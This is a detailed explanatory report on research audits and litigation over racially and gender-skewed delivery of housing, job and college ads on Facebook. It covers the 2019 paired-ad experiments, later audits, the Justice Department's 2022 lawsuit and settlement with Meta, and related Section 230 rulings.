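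About 10% of deliveries went to people outside the six markets, whose race the team could not infer. (The first version of the paper wrongly put this at 40% to 50%.) The proportion was similar for every ad, so it probably did not create differences between them. The team would have assigned the wrong race to any voter who had moved from one set of markets to the other. If 5% of each group had moved this way, a true gap of 20 percentage points between two ads would appear as 18. Imana and colleagues showed in 2024 that such mistakes generally make an auditor underestimate skew or miss it.

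### Eleven kinds of job

The researchers advertised for artificial intelligence developers, doctors, janitors, lawyers, lumberjacks, nurses, preschool teachers, restaurant cashiers, secretaries, supermarket clerks and taxi drivers. The ad for each job had its own text and linked to matching listings on a real job site. They made five versions of each ad. Four showed a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman, and the fifth showed a suitable scene without people. All 55 ads ran for 24 hours with the same target audience, bidding strategy and objective (clicks).

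The audience for the lumberjack ads was 90% male and 72% white. The supermarket ads' audience was 85% female, and the taxi ads' audience was 75% Black. The audience for the janitor ads was more than 65% female and more than 75% Black. The secretary and preschool ads also went mainly to women, while the ads for artificial intelligence developers skewed white.

Eleven jobs make 55 possible pairs, and with so many comparisons a few differences could look significant by chance. The team combined the five versions of each ad and divided its usual 1% threshold for statistical significance by 55. Most of the differences between jobs were still significant.

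The gender results are the strongest evidence in the study. Facebook reported the viewers' gender, so the researchers didn't have to infer it. Competition from other advertisers can't explain why one ad reached mostly men and another mostly women, because both ran at the same time and targeted the same users on the same terms. The researchers also used five pictures for each job, so the results don't depend on one unusual photograph.

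The racial results for jobs are less secure because they rest on audience C, where all the white users came from Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham and all the Black users came from other markets. The lumberjack ads reached about 2.6 white users for each Black user, while the taxi ads reached one white user for every three Black users. For region alone to produce that difference, the ratio of users reached in Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham to users reached elsewhere would have to be nearly eight times as high for the lumberjack ads as for the taxi ads, regardless of race. That is hard to believe, though region may account for some of the gap.

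### Four housing ads

The housing test was smaller. The team wrote one ad each for a cheap home to buy, a luxury home to buy, a cheap rental and a luxury rental. The wording and picture conveyed the price, and each ad linked to real listings in North Carolina. A fifth ad, with generic text and a link to Google, served as a baseline. The team ran all five for 12 hours with the same bidding strategy and the goal of getting clicks. Each ad ran once to audience A and once to audience B.

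The estimated share of white users ranged from 27% for the luxury rental to 49% for the cheap home for sale. The other two housing ads fell in between. The researchers found little skew by gender.

To check whether such a gap could be a matter of chance, they used a standard test for the difference between two proportions:

**Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the white shares of the two audiences, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people reached, and p is the white share of both audiences combined. For ads that ran to more than one audience, the team added up the people reached. They counted a difference as significant if Z was at least 2.576, a threshold that chance alone would reach 1% of the time. A gap between 27% and 49% would meet this threshold with only about 65 people in each audience, so sampling error is not a serious concern here.

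The evidence of skew is the gap of 22 percentage points between the luxury rental and the cheap home to buy, two ads that had the same opportunities to reach the same people. The 27% figure alone does not prove that Facebook steered the luxury rental away from white users. The target audiences contained equal numbers of Black and white voters, but the generic Google ad also reached an audience that was roughly 72% Black. More of the Black voters may have had Facebook accounts that the company could match, or they may have been online more during the test. Compared with the Google ad, the luxury rental's delivery was ordinary, while the cheap home was shown unusually often to white users.

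The housing evidence is weaker than the job evidence. The gap is less than half as large as the racial gap between lumberjack and taxi ads. Each type of home had only one ad with one picture, and the bodybuilding experiment had shown how much a picture can affect who sees an ad. A different photograph of the luxury apartment might have produced a different audience, and the researchers say they cannot tell which features of the ads caused the skew. The statistical test measures chance variation in who saw these ads, not variation between one rental ad and another. The housing test does handle location better, though, because each ad ran to both audiences.

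The Intercept reported much larger numbers in 2019: some of the housing ads reached audiences more than 85% white, others reached audiences more than 65% Black, and ads for houses for sale reached audiences that were 75% white. Those figures come from the paper's first version. The version that passed peer review later that year gives the range of 27% to 49%.

### What the experiments left unknown

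Paired ads can show that content changed delivery, but not why it did. Facebook's model may have predicted clicks accurately, exaggerated a real difference between groups, or relied on an outdated stereotype. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's ad-serving algorithm discriminates by gender and race* (2019) plausibly suggested that if more minority users had clicked on rental ads in the past, a model trained on those clicks would keep showing them rentals. Ali and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also did not measure whether the people who saw a job ad were better qualified for the job than those who did not, a difference that later audits tried to control for.

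Running the ads at the same time gives them the same rival advertisers, but those rivals still affect the result. In a real auction, the three factors in the simplified formula don't simply multiply, because the effect of a difference in predicted clicks depends on rivals' bids, as in the landlord example. The same two housing ads might therefore show a gap of 10 percentage points one week and 30 another. The experiments are better evidence of a skew's existence and direction than of its size.

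Four ads in one state also can't show how large the skew was across the housing ads on Facebook. The researchers sensibly chose ads that differed sharply, and they make no claim about housing ads in general. They argue that if skew appears so readily in a small set of ads, real advertisers probably experience it too, which seems reasonable. There is also some evidence from outside Facebook. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) found a consistent skew toward men in a state agency's real Google campaign for people starting businesses. But only Facebook could have calculated the average size of the effect on its platform or how many housing ads were affected.

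Facebook gave the researchers totals, not names, so they could not identify a particular Black user who would have seen the ad for a cheap home under a different system, let alone one who would have bought it. Ali and colleagues call what they measured "skew" and do not claim that every skew is wrong. They consider the cosmetics ad unlikely to raise a legal problem, but they say the skew for housing and jobs is potentially discriminatory in the legal sense.

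Even with these gaps, the study helped with proving causation, which is what makes disparate-impact claims difficult. Facebook could no longer attribute a skewed audience entirely to the advertiser's choices or to competition, because the experiments had held both constant. Imana and colleagues describe the study as a starting point for the Justice Department's later lawsuit.

### Facebook's response, and later figures from Meta's researchers

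In a statement to reporters, Facebook did not dispute the findings. It said it opposed discrimination in any form, that its changes to targeting were "only a first step", and that it had been examining its delivery system with academics and civil rights experts. It promised no specific change to delivery. The researchers labeled their results on race as estimates at the company's request.

Ali and colleagues call Facebook's earlier argument in court, that advertisers were responsible for who saw their ads, misleading in light of these results.

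Six years later, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) published *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, a study of 181,890 tests in which advertisers had compared two or more versions of a campaign. Four of the five authors worked for Meta at least part time, and no outsider could match the scale of their data. According to the paper, different versions reach different kinds of people by design, because an advertiser wants to know how each version will perform once Meta has found an audience for it.

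They compared the audiences on gender, age, location and other traits, and on 72 numbers that Meta uses to summarize what it knows about a user. In 22% of these comparisons, the standardized difference (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread among users) was above 0.2. For gender, a difference of 0.2 is roughly the gap between an audience that is 45% men and one that is 55% men. The two most different housing ads in the 2019 study differed by about 0.47 on the same measure.

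These figures show that unequal delivery is common on Meta's platforms, but they don't measure the problem at issue in the housing case. The study did not examine race or housing ads separately, and many of the campaigns differed in budget, targeting or placement as well as content. The imbalance disappeared when Burtch and colleagues kept only the tests with identical, tightly restricted settings, though just three tests in the original sample qualified. They got the same result from 17 more such tests in two years of data and one they ran themselves.

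This result may be compatible with the 2019 experiments, even though the ads in those experiments reached very different people with the same settings. An advertiser who tests two versions of an ad is usually selling the same product in both, while Ali and colleagues compared ads for lumberjack jobs with ads for supermarket jobs. Restrictive settings also leave the delivery system fewer choices. In their own test, Burtch and colleagues confined the ads to Facebook's news feed instead of letting Meta divide them between Facebook and Instagram. Twenty-one tests are too few to show that such settings would prevent skew in housing ads, and very few advertisers use them.

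## 2019 to 2024: later audits and the dispute over what causes the skew

The 2019 experiments showed that an ad's content changes who sees it on Facebook, but not why. Corpus and Koenecke name three main causes of skew: the platform's predictions of relevance, competition from other advertisers, and real differences in how often groups respond to ads. Other researchers have focused on the people pictured in an ad, who can shape the platform's predictions. These causes can all affect the same ad, but they don't all have the same remedy.

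### When one group costs more to reach

*Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that competition causes the skew. It reports a test of a Facebook ad that offered information about careers in science, technology, engineering and math. The ad ran in 191 countries for a small careers website, with the same settings for men and women. Men received about 2.5 million impressions and women about 2.0 million. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, where men received 45% more impressions than women.

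Women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than men did, on average, at 0.167% of impressions compared with 0.131%. Women also made up a majority of Facebook's American users, at 54%. The researchers checked whether the gap was larger in countries where fewer women worked or went to school, and found no significant relationship. That check was weak because each measure covered fewer than half of the countries.

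They then looked at the bids Facebook suggested to advertisers for each group, which averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women. Among people aged 25 to 44, the difference was 10 to 13 cents. In most countries the careers website bid no more than 20 cents a click for anyone, so it probably lost more of the auctions for women. This would also explain why it paid the same average price for a click from either gender, about 12 cents, since the average excludes users who were too expensive for it to reach.

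Data from an online retailer suggested why it might cost more to show ads to women. Women who clicked on the retailer's ads were more likely than men to add something to their shopping carts. A retailer can therefore outbid a careers website to reach women without intending to keep engineering job ads from them.

The click rates are hard to interpret because the women who saw the ad were not a random sample. If women cost more to reach, the ad mainly wins auctions for women with unusually high predicted click rates. Those women could click more often than men even if the average woman was less interested than the average man. The same pattern would appear if Facebook's model underestimated women's interest, so that the ad reached only the women it rated most likely to click. The suggested bids favor the price explanation, but Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on this point suggestive.

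In a repeat of the test on three other platforms in the United States, men received more impressions on all three. On Instagram, women received about one impression in seven. Men also clicked more often there, and a woman's click cost $1.74, compared with 95 cents for a man's, so both prices and predicted clicks may have reduced women's share of impressions.

Competition explains a skew that many ads share, but it can't by itself account for the differences in delivery between the job ads that ran at the same time in 2019.

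### The person in the picture

Ali and colleagues had included people of different races and genders in their 2019 job ads, but could not tell whether the person pictured affected delivery. Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*. They bought 100 stock photos, five for each combination of two races, two genders and five age groups, and ran them all with the same text and link. They again inferred viewers' race from voter records and location, this time with Florida and North Carolina as the two regions.

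Ads picturing a Black person reached an audience that was 74% Black, compared with 56% for ads picturing a white person. Ads with photos of children went more to women. Ads with photos of teenage girls went mostly to men, and men over 55 received a disproportionate share of the ads picturing younger women.

Stock photos also differ in clothing, lighting and expression. To control for this, the team used software to generate five faces, then changed each one's apparent race, gender and age while keeping the rest of the picture nearly the same. Among users under 45, a Black face raised the Black share of the audience by 23 percentage points, close to the 25 points for stock photos. The control worked less well for gender, because making a face look female also tended to give it a bigger smile.

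The researchers then pasted the adult faces onto pictures for the 11 jobs in the 2019 study. The audience for the lumber job ad was 55% Black when it showed a Black man and 28% Black when it showed a white man. Across all the jobs, showing a Black face raised the Black share of the audience by about 10 percentage points. The gender of the person pictured had no measurable effect on how many women saw a job ad. These ads went through Facebook's restricted portal for employment ads, so the 2019 limits on targeting had not removed the effect of race.

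Facebook's model may have learned that people click on faces like their own, though the older men who were shown pictures of young women don't fit that pattern. Kaplan and colleagues did not test whether clicks explained the results. They point out that an employer could use pictures of Black workers to reach more Black applicants, and that an employer who always pictures white men may reach fewer Black applicants. A landlord who wanted to avoid Black tenants could use the same effect without changing the targeting settings.

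### Equal qualifications, different workforces

A platform could accept these findings and still deny that it discriminates. It could argue that more men may have the skills or experience for logging, and that its software is showing the ads to the best candidates. American employment law lets employers look for qualified people, so a skew that reflects qualifications may be lawful. The 2019 study compared ads for very different jobs, so it could not rule out this explanation.

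Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, answered it by pairing similar jobs at employers with different workforces:

| Job | Employer expected to reach more men | Employer expected to reach more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's: 98% of drivers are men | Instacart: more than 50% of drivers are women |
| Software engineer | Nvidia: 19% of all employees are women | Netflix: 35% of technical employees are women |
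| Sales associate | Leith Automotive: women hold 17.9% of such jobs at car dealerships | Reeds Jewelers: women hold 62% of such jobs at jewelry stores |

Someone who can deliver pizza can usually deliver groceries, so if both driver ads run at the same time to the same audience, the pool of qualified people online is the same for each. A platform that selected viewers only by their qualifications would show both ads to about the same proportion of women. If it had also learned from who usually does each job, it would show the Instacart ad to a higher proportion of women.

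The team ran each pair on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, using three audiences drawn from North Carolina voter records. To keep the ads as neutral as possible, they used company logos or pictures of offices. They set both platforms to aim the ads at people likely to respond.

All nine comparisons on Facebook showed a significant skew in the same direction as the existing workforces, while eight of the nine on LinkedIn showed no significant skew. The exception, a pair of sales ads, barely passed the threshold for significance, and the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the skew. One such result isn't surprising, since nine independent tests at this threshold would produce at least one false positive 37% of the time.

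The LinkedIn result is less certain than the Facebook one. LinkedIn did not report viewers' gender, so the team inferred it from their counties. But LinkedIn also withheld the location of viewers in counties with very few of them. For one of the audiences, the missing locations left 31% to 44% of each ad's impressions unclassified. In that run, women accounted for 49% of the classified impressions for Domino's and 54% for Instacart. The difference was in the expected direction but too small to distinguish from chance with so few impressions, so LinkedIn may have had a modest skew that the audit could not detect.

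Imana and colleagues also changed the goal of the Facebook ads from getting responses to reaching as many people as possible. The gaps narrowed, but seven of the nine comparisons still showed a significant skew. This matters for deciding who is responsible, because Facebook could argue that an advertiser who asks for responses has asked for whatever audience responds most, and could invoke Section 230. That argument is much weaker when the advertiser asks only for reach.

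The audit rules out a difference in qualifications as the explanation, but not a difference in interest. Women may know Instacart better or prefer delivering groceries, and some men may prefer selling cars to selling jewelry. Imana and colleagues reply that engagement may not justify a gender skew under employment law, because engagement doesn't measure whether someone can do the job.

### For-profit and public colleges

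Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, adapted this method to race. They paired for-profit colleges with public ones that offered similar access to online degrees but had far fewer Black students:

| For-profit college | Black students | Public college | Black students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer University | 79% | Colorado State University | 7% |
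| American InterContinental University | 29% | Fort Hays State University | 2% |
| Monroe College | 42% | Arizona State University | 7% |

All six colleges admitted about half of their applicants or more. The first ads used the same headline, apart from the college's name, and showed a campus or logo. The team ran each pair twice in North Carolina, swapping the regions from which it drew Black and white users.

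In all six comparisons, the for-profit college's ad reached a higher proportion of Black users, and the difference was significant in five. The sixth involved American InterContinental and Fort Hays, the pair with the smallest difference in enrollment. When the researchers switched to pictures of students' faces from the colleges' real ads, the skew grew and became significant for every pair. In one comparison, the gap between Strayer and Colorado State rose from 7 percentage points to 11.

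They also tested three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. The ad for one of them, DeVry, reached an audience that was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's ad. The difference was significant for two of the three universities.

With ads for for-profit colleges, the possible harm comes from seeing an ad too often. Imana and colleagues cite research showing that students at these colleges default on more loans and earn less than comparable students elsewhere. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023) points to a similar problem in real users' feeds. Among ads whose advertisers had left the targeting on its default setting, scams made up a larger share of those shown to Hispanic participants. That study did not use paired ads, so competition may explain part of the difference. Education ads later led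 to a separate lawsuit against Meta.

The education audit gives good evidence that delivery differed by race, but weaker evidence of why. Meta's software was not copying the colleges' enrollment, since Strayer's and Colorado State's student bodies differed by 72 percentage points while their ad audiences differed by only 7 to 11. The researchers suspect that Black users get higher relevance scores for for-profit colleges because these colleges have long recruited Black students and the model learns from similar users' responses. They acknowledge that familiarity with a college's name could also matter. Years of advertising to Black communities would produce that familiarity, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

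### When accurate predictions can still discriminate

If Meta's predictions are accurate and the groups do differ in their interests, personalization has benefits, especially for a landlord or employer with a small budget. Corpus and Koenecke note that when groups respond at different rates, equal delivery makes ads less effective even if the predictions are perfect. Forcing equality can also hurt the people it is meant to help. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, identifies cases where rules intended to make automated decisions fairer leave some groups significantly worse off.

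In the landlord example, group A clicks on 2.0% of impressions and group B on 1.5%, and a thousand impressions cost $17 in either group. A budget of $100 buys about 5,900 impressions. The landlord gets 118 clicks if all the impressions go to group A, and 103 if they are split equally between the groups, with 59 from group A and 44 from group B.

With equal delivery, the landlord therefore loses about one click in eight. Group A contributes 59 fewer clicks, so equal delivery does not increase the number of people who find the apartment. The argument for it has to be that, without it, interested people in group B will keep missing homes that similar people in group A hear about.

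A skew can reflect real behavior and still be discriminatory, because that behavior may be a poor basis for deciding who sees an ad. A click measures curiosity about an ad, not the ability to do a job or pay the rent. People's habits may also reflect earlier exclusion. An employer who posted vacancies only in the men's locker room could not justify it by showing that most applicants were men.

Accuracy is not a complete legal defense either, because a less discriminatory alternative can still defeat it.

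Researchers do not agree on when skew counts as discrimination. In the 2021 job audit, the word applies only to skew that qualifications can't explain. By 2025, Imana and colleagues were using it for any disproportionate delivery caused by the platform's own machine-learning choices, which could include accurate predictions of interest. Lambrecht and Tucker write of "apparently discriminatory" outcomes when prices are the cause, and Kaplan and colleagues decline to guess how the law would treat their results.

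The 2021 standard seems the most useful in court, because it tests whether a specific legitimate reason explains a skew. A housing version, which none of these later studies ran, might pair ads for two similar apartments at the same rent in neighborhoods with different racial makeups.

According to the education audit, its results shift the burden to Meta, which would have to justify the source of the bias. But under HUD's 2013 rule, the plaintiff must first tie the disparity to a particular practice. Paired ads provide much of the evidence for that link. A company should not have to justify every difference between two audiences, but it would be unreasonable to also require plaintiffs to prove that Meta's predictions are wrong, when only Meta can see them. Plaintiffs face the same lack of access at the last stage, when they have to propose a better way to deliver ads.

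### Which remedy fits which cause

| Cause of the skew | What could reduce it | What would probably not |
|---|---|---|
| Other advertisers pay more to reach one group | A higher bid or a separate budget for that group | Deleting demographic data from the model |
| The software responds to the people pictured | Ads that show a range of people, or predictions that ignore this feature | Tighter limits on targeting |
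| The model underestimates one group's interest | Better training data and checks of accuracy for each group | Broader targeting |
| Groups really do respond at different rates | A goal other than clicks, or a limit on the skew itself | More accurate predictions |

Advertisers can't apply some of these remedies themselves. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to fix the imbalance in their careers ad by running separate campaigns for men and women. Facebook rejected the single-gender ad because its rules, based on federal employment law, barred job advertisers from excluding either gender. The researchers suggested that platforms offer an option to distribute an ad equally across groups. They also doubted that publishing the algorithm would help regulators, who would probably find only a program designed to keep advertisers' costs down.

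A platform can also measure who is seeing an ad and adjust its bids to bring the audience closer to a chosen target. This can work whether the skew comes from prices, pictures or predictions, so nobody has to settle the dispute over causes first. But a system that doesn't distinguish between causes will also correct differences that have a legitimate explanation, and someone has to choose the target.

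## 2022: the federal lawsuit and the settlement

The federal government was preparing its own case while researchers tested Facebook's ads from the outside. In August 2018, HUD's assistant secretary for fair housing filed a complaint against Facebook with the department. HUD investigated for seven months and charged the company with violating the Fair Housing Act on March 28, 2019, the day before a judge approved Facebook's settlement with the fair housing groups.

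HUD did not consider that settlement enough. Department official Raffi Williams said in the Associated Press' *US charges Facebook with high-tech housing discrimination* (2019) that HUD still had a responsibility to act until it could verify that the discrimination had ended. A Facebook spokesperson said in Axios' *HUD files charges against Facebook over ad discrimination* (2019) that talks had broken down over HUD's demand for user data.

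### What HUD charged

Much of HUD's *Charge of Discrimination* concerned targeting options that Facebook had just promised to remove. The rest concerned ad delivery. HUD alleged that Facebook considered sex, and close proxies for other protected traits, when choosing who would see an ad and when pricing the ad for each person. The proxies could include the pages people visited, the apps they had and where they went during the day.

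HUD also cited a 2016 Facebook help page, which told advertisers that if there were "more and cheaper opportunities among men than women", the system would automatically spend more of their budget on men. This was the same price effect that Lambrecht and Tucker had inferred from their careers ad.

According to HUD, a landlord could not reach a broad audience even if they wanted to, because Facebook generally would not show an ad to people it considered unlikely to respond. This seems overstated, since Ali and colleagues found that ads with bigger budgets reached more women.

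In April 2019, Facebook chose to have the charge heard in federal court rather than by a HUD judge. The Justice Department then had 30 days to sue. The two sides agreed to extend that deadline and negotiated for more than three years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motion for Approval* (2022). On June 21, 2022, the last day of the extension, the department filed its lawsuit and a signed settlement together.

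### Three allegations

The lawsuit was the Justice Department's first to challenge algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2022) attacked three parts of Meta's ad system and made both kinds of discrimination claim against each:

| Part of the system | Disparate treatment: what Meta allegedly did intentionally | Disparate impact: traits affected |
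|---|---|---|
| Targeting options | Built categories from protected traits and let housing advertisers exclude people by them | All protected traits |
| Lookalike and Special Ad Audiences | Gave the algorithm users' sex and, after 2019, other data that reflected it | At least sex |
| Delivery algorithms | Supplied data on protected traits and failed to prevent or correct decisions based on them | At least race |

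The targeting allegation mostly repeated what ProPublica and the fair housing groups had found, but the government added evidence against Facebook's claim that its ethnic labels did not mean race. In March 2016, a Facebook executive told a conference panel that the ad system could identify "who is in the African American demographic". The government also alleged that in April 2021 advertisers could still target credit ads with options that Facebook claimed to have prohibited.

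The department relied on tests by Sapiezynski and colleagues for its claims about Special Ad Audiences. When the source list contained only men, the Lookalike ad's audience was 99% male and the Special Ad version's was more than 95% male. The department alleged that Facebook employees had acknowledged in 2018 that removing protected traits from the inputs would not be enough. If so, some employees expected the remedy to fail before Facebook agreed to it in March 2019.

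The delivery allegation was the most novel. The government argued that Meta had deliberately given its algorithms almost everything it knew about people, including their sex, the skin tone of their cartoon avatars and their membership in groups such as "Single Black Mothers". It also argued that if a protected trait helped predict who would click, the algorithms were "designed to determine relevance based, in part, on that characteristic". The government did not need to claim that anyone at Meta wanted to keep Black users away from housing ads.

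The department also alleged that Facebook acknowledged in 2018 that its delivery algorithms used race and sex among their variables, and recognized that this involved disparate treatment. Such an acknowledgment could have been strong evidence at trial, but the complaint does not quote the documents or statements behind this claim, and Meta denied every allegation.

Another argument was that past exclusions had skewed the data from which the algorithms learned. Before 2019, landlords could hide ads from mothers or Black users, who then had no chance to click on them. A model trained on data from those years could wrongly predict that these users had little interest in housing ads, and so keep withholding the ads after the exclusion tools were gone. This is plausible, though the government did not estimate the size of the effect.

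### The government's own ad tests

The Justice Department had also bought ads for single-family homes in two adjacent towns in the New York area, one more than 60% African American and the other more than 90% white. It randomly selected real ads for homes in each town, then placed more than 150 ads aimed at people who lived near the towns but not in them. The target audience contained equal numbers of Black and white users of similar income, age and sex.

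Facebook delivered the ads more than 80,000 times. The ads for the mostly white town went disproportionately to white users, and those for the mostly Black town to Black users. The department said that further tests had ruled out users' expressed interest in either town as the cause, and that it had also found racial disparities in other parts of the country.

This evidence was more relevant to the legal question than the 2019 housing test, because the ads were for real homes and the pattern could reinforce segregation. Home prices differed between the towns, but matching the users' incomes made price a less likely explanation. The main weakness is that the department didn't publish the size of the disparities, which it called "substantial and highly statistically significant", so outsiders can't compare them with the academic results.

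The government also had an answer to the objection that hiding an ad does not make a home unavailable. The Fair Housing Act separately forbids telling people, because of a protected trait, that an available home is unavailable. HUD's regulations extend this ban to limiting information about suitably priced homes "by word or conduct". That wording fits a withheld ad better than the statute's does, although Meta could still have argued that it told the user nothing.

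### What Meta agreed to do

Judge John G. Koeltl approved the settlement on June 27, 2022. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required only one payment, a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act. In 2021, Meta earned that much from advertising about every 32 seconds. The department had also sought damages for the people affected, but the settlement provided none.

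Meta had to stop delivering housing ads through Special Ad Audiences by December 31, 2022, and could not offer housing advertisers Lookalike Audiences instead. It also had to keep the 2019 limits on targeting. The government had 30 days to object to any targeting option Meta wanted to add, and Meta could not add a disputed option without the court's approval.

Other clauses dealt with weak enforcement. Meta had to keep looking for housing ads that advertisers had not declared. Every four months, it had to report how many ads in a sample its checks had missed or wrongly flagged. The rules covered ads for homes, mortgages, homeowner's insurance and home appraisals. Meta also had to maintain its public library of housing ads and train several teams, including the engineers who worked on its ranking models, in fair housing law.

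Meta's main obligation was to build the Variance Reduction System, which had to reduce differences by sex and estimated race or ethnicity between the people eligible to see an ad and the people who actually saw it. The settlement measured both audiences in impressions, so eligible people who had seen more ads in the previous 30 days counted for more. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men are eligible for an ad, and the women saw an average of 300 ads each in that period and the men 200. The benchmark is then 60% women, and an ad with 60% of its impressions among women has no gap to correct.

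### The December deadline

In June 2022 the two sides had not decided how much the system had to reduce these differences. They had until December 16 to agree on targets. If they failed, the settlement would become void after December 31 and both sides would return to their earlier legal positions. Damian Williams, the U.S. attorney in Manhattan, said in the Department of Justice's *United States Attorney Resolves Groundbreaking Suit Against Meta Platforms, Inc* that his office would proceed with the lawsuit if that happened.

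If the parties agreed, Meta had to start using the system by December 31, and the settlement would last four years from its approval. The judge granted a short extension. On January 9, 2023, the parties told him in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc. f/k/a Facebook, Inc* (2023) that they had agreed on targets to be phased in during 2023, so the settlement would expire on June 27, 2026.

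The deadline put pressure on both sides, since Meta could face a public trial and the government would have to argue an untested theory. But the government gave up much of its leverage early. The settlement permanently released Meta from the government's claims about its past conduct once Meta put the system into operation, before anyone knew whether the system would meet the targets. After that, the government could still enforce the settlement but could not revive the original case.

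### Who checked the results and settled disputes

Meta had 45 days to propose an independent reviewer with expertise in algorithmic fairness. The Justice Department could reject the choice and suggest someone else, and if the two sides still disagreed, the judge would decide. Neither side could propose a reviewer who had worked for either of them on the case. Meta proposed Guidehouse, a consulting firm, and the Justice Department agreed.

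Meta paid the reviewer, Guidehouse, which is a reason for caution, though the government's right to reject a candidate offered some protection. A bigger limitation was that Guidehouse was required only to verify every four months whether Meta had met the agreed targets, not to judge whether ad delivery was discriminatory. Meta could also mark information as confidential, which barred Guidehouse from sharing it with anyone but the government.

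If Meta refused to provide information that the reviewer considered necessary, Meta and the reviewer had ten business days to resolve the dispute. If they failed, the Justice Department and Meta had another 20 business days to resolve it before they had to take it to the judge.

If Meta missed a target, it had to explain the failure and say how it would fix it, but it faced no immediate penalty. The government could begin the formal dispute process only after Meta missed targets two periods in a row, and that process required 60 days of talks before the government could go to court. About ten months could therefore pass between the start of the first missed period and a request for a court-ordered remedy.

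### The traits the system left out

The Fair Housing Act protects seven traits, and the limits on targeting options covered all of them. The new delivery system had to address only sex and estimated race or ethnicity. It did not have to address religion, disability or familial status, and it covered national origin only where that overlaps with an ethnic group. Meta's delivery algorithms could therefore show an apartment ad to very few parents without breaching the new system's requirements.

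The settlement gives no reason for this, but ease of measurement probably played a part. Users report their sex to Meta. For race, the settlement named Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability of a person's race or ethnicity from their surname and where they live. There is no equally convenient method for religion or disability, so Meta would have had to infer these sensitive facts from people's behavior.

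Leaving out familial status is harder to justify on those grounds. Facebook had already sorted parents into categories for advertisers, some as narrow as "parents with toddlers (01-02 years)". Those labels were imperfect, as are estimates of race based on surnames. *Facebook Settles Lawsuit Stemming from HUD Discrimination Complaint* (Hendrix, 2022) quotes a statement from Meta that it would also balance housing ads by age, which the Act does not protect.

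### Settlement without a ruling

Meta denied all wrongdoing and disputed that the Fair Housing Act applied to what it had done. The settlement contains no admission or finding of liability.

Judge Koeltl's approval also left open whether skewed ad delivery violates the Act and whether Section 230 would have protected Meta, so the case set no precedent on either question. Under the standard the parties cited, a judge approves a settlement with the government if it is fair and reasonable and does not harm the public interest. The judge does not decide who would have won.

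### What other courts said about Section 230

Federal prosecutors had argued in 2018, in support of the fair housing groups, that Section 230 did not protect Facebook from liability for delivering housing ads. Two courts in California later rejected Meta's Section 230 defense in similar cases. Both courts were deciding only whether a lawsuit could continue, so they had to assume the plaintiffs' factual claims were true.

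In the Ninth Circuit's *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc* (2023), Rosemarie Vargas, a disabled Hispanic single mother in New York, said that she and a white friend had searched for housing on Facebook side by side, using the same criteria, and that the friend saw more ads in places Vargas preferred. MediaPost's *Meta Must Face Discrimination Claims Over Former Ad-Targeting Options* reported that the trial judge had dismissed the case, reasoning partly that Facebook's targeting tools were neutral because they served many kinds of advertisers.

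Two of the three appeals judges disagreed. They held that Facebook had helped develop the allegedly illegal content because it created the categories, decided which users belonged in them and gave landlords menus for excluding people. The third judge would have dismissed the case because Vargas had not shown that any advertiser had excluded her. She had not said whether her friend's results were paid ads, the only kind that used the targeting tools.

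*Vargas* mainly concerned tools that Facebook had since withdrawn from housing advertisers, and the decision is not binding precedent. The California Court of Appeal went further in *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023). Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old woman, said Facebook kept life insurance ads from her because of her age and sex. The court held that Section 230 did not protect the targeting menus, the Lookalike tool or the delivery algorithm, since Facebook allegedly used age and sex to decide who saw an ad even when the advertiser had not asked it to.

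Liapes sued under a California civil rights law that requires proof of intentional discrimination. The court found that an algorithm that expressly relies on sex and age is not a neutral practice, and that wanting to earn more from ads does not excuse a company's use of it. The ruling supports the Justice Department's disparate-treatment theory, but it is less helpful against an algorithm that produces the same skew without using demographic data.

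Goldman's *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?* (2023) criticized the *Liapes* court for treating the publication of ads like the sale of goods in a shop. His *Uh-Oh, the Ninth Circuit Is Messing Again With Its Roommates Ruling* objected that, under *Vargas*, Facebook could lose its protection just by offering targeting options, even if no advertiser used them. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Amicus Brief* argued that with so many ads and users, some correlation between delivery and protected traits is probably inevitable.

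The underlying disagreement is whether choosing an audience counts as publishing someone else's ad or as Meta's own conduct. Meta's best argument is that the landlord writes the ad and that publishers have always decided what to show to whom. The reply is that the alleged wrong is the choice of audience, not the landlord's words, and that Meta itself makes that choice in delivery. This reply seems more convincing for delivery than for targeting, where the advertiser helps choose the audience. Neither ruling binds the New York federal court that handled the Justice Department's case.

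A 2026 ruling about scam ads also went against Meta. Tushnet (2026) reports in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* that the ruling depended on whether Meta had helped create the ads, so it is less relevant to who sees them.

### Is a demographic target itself discriminatory?

To comply with the settlement, Meta had to estimate the racial makeup of an ad's audience, compare it with a benchmark and change the ad's delivery if the two differed too much. A critic could call that race-based treatment. Ad budgets are limited, so an extra impression for a Black user may mean one fewer for a white user, whom the Fair Housing Act also protects.

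The Supreme Court's 2015 warning about racial targets in court orders gives this objection some weight. *The lingering constitutional problem with disparate impact* (Fa, 2015) pointed to that warning on the day of the decision and argued that the constitutional problem remained. The Court also cautioned against using race in a "pervasive and explicit manner", which could describe a system that measures race for every housing ad.

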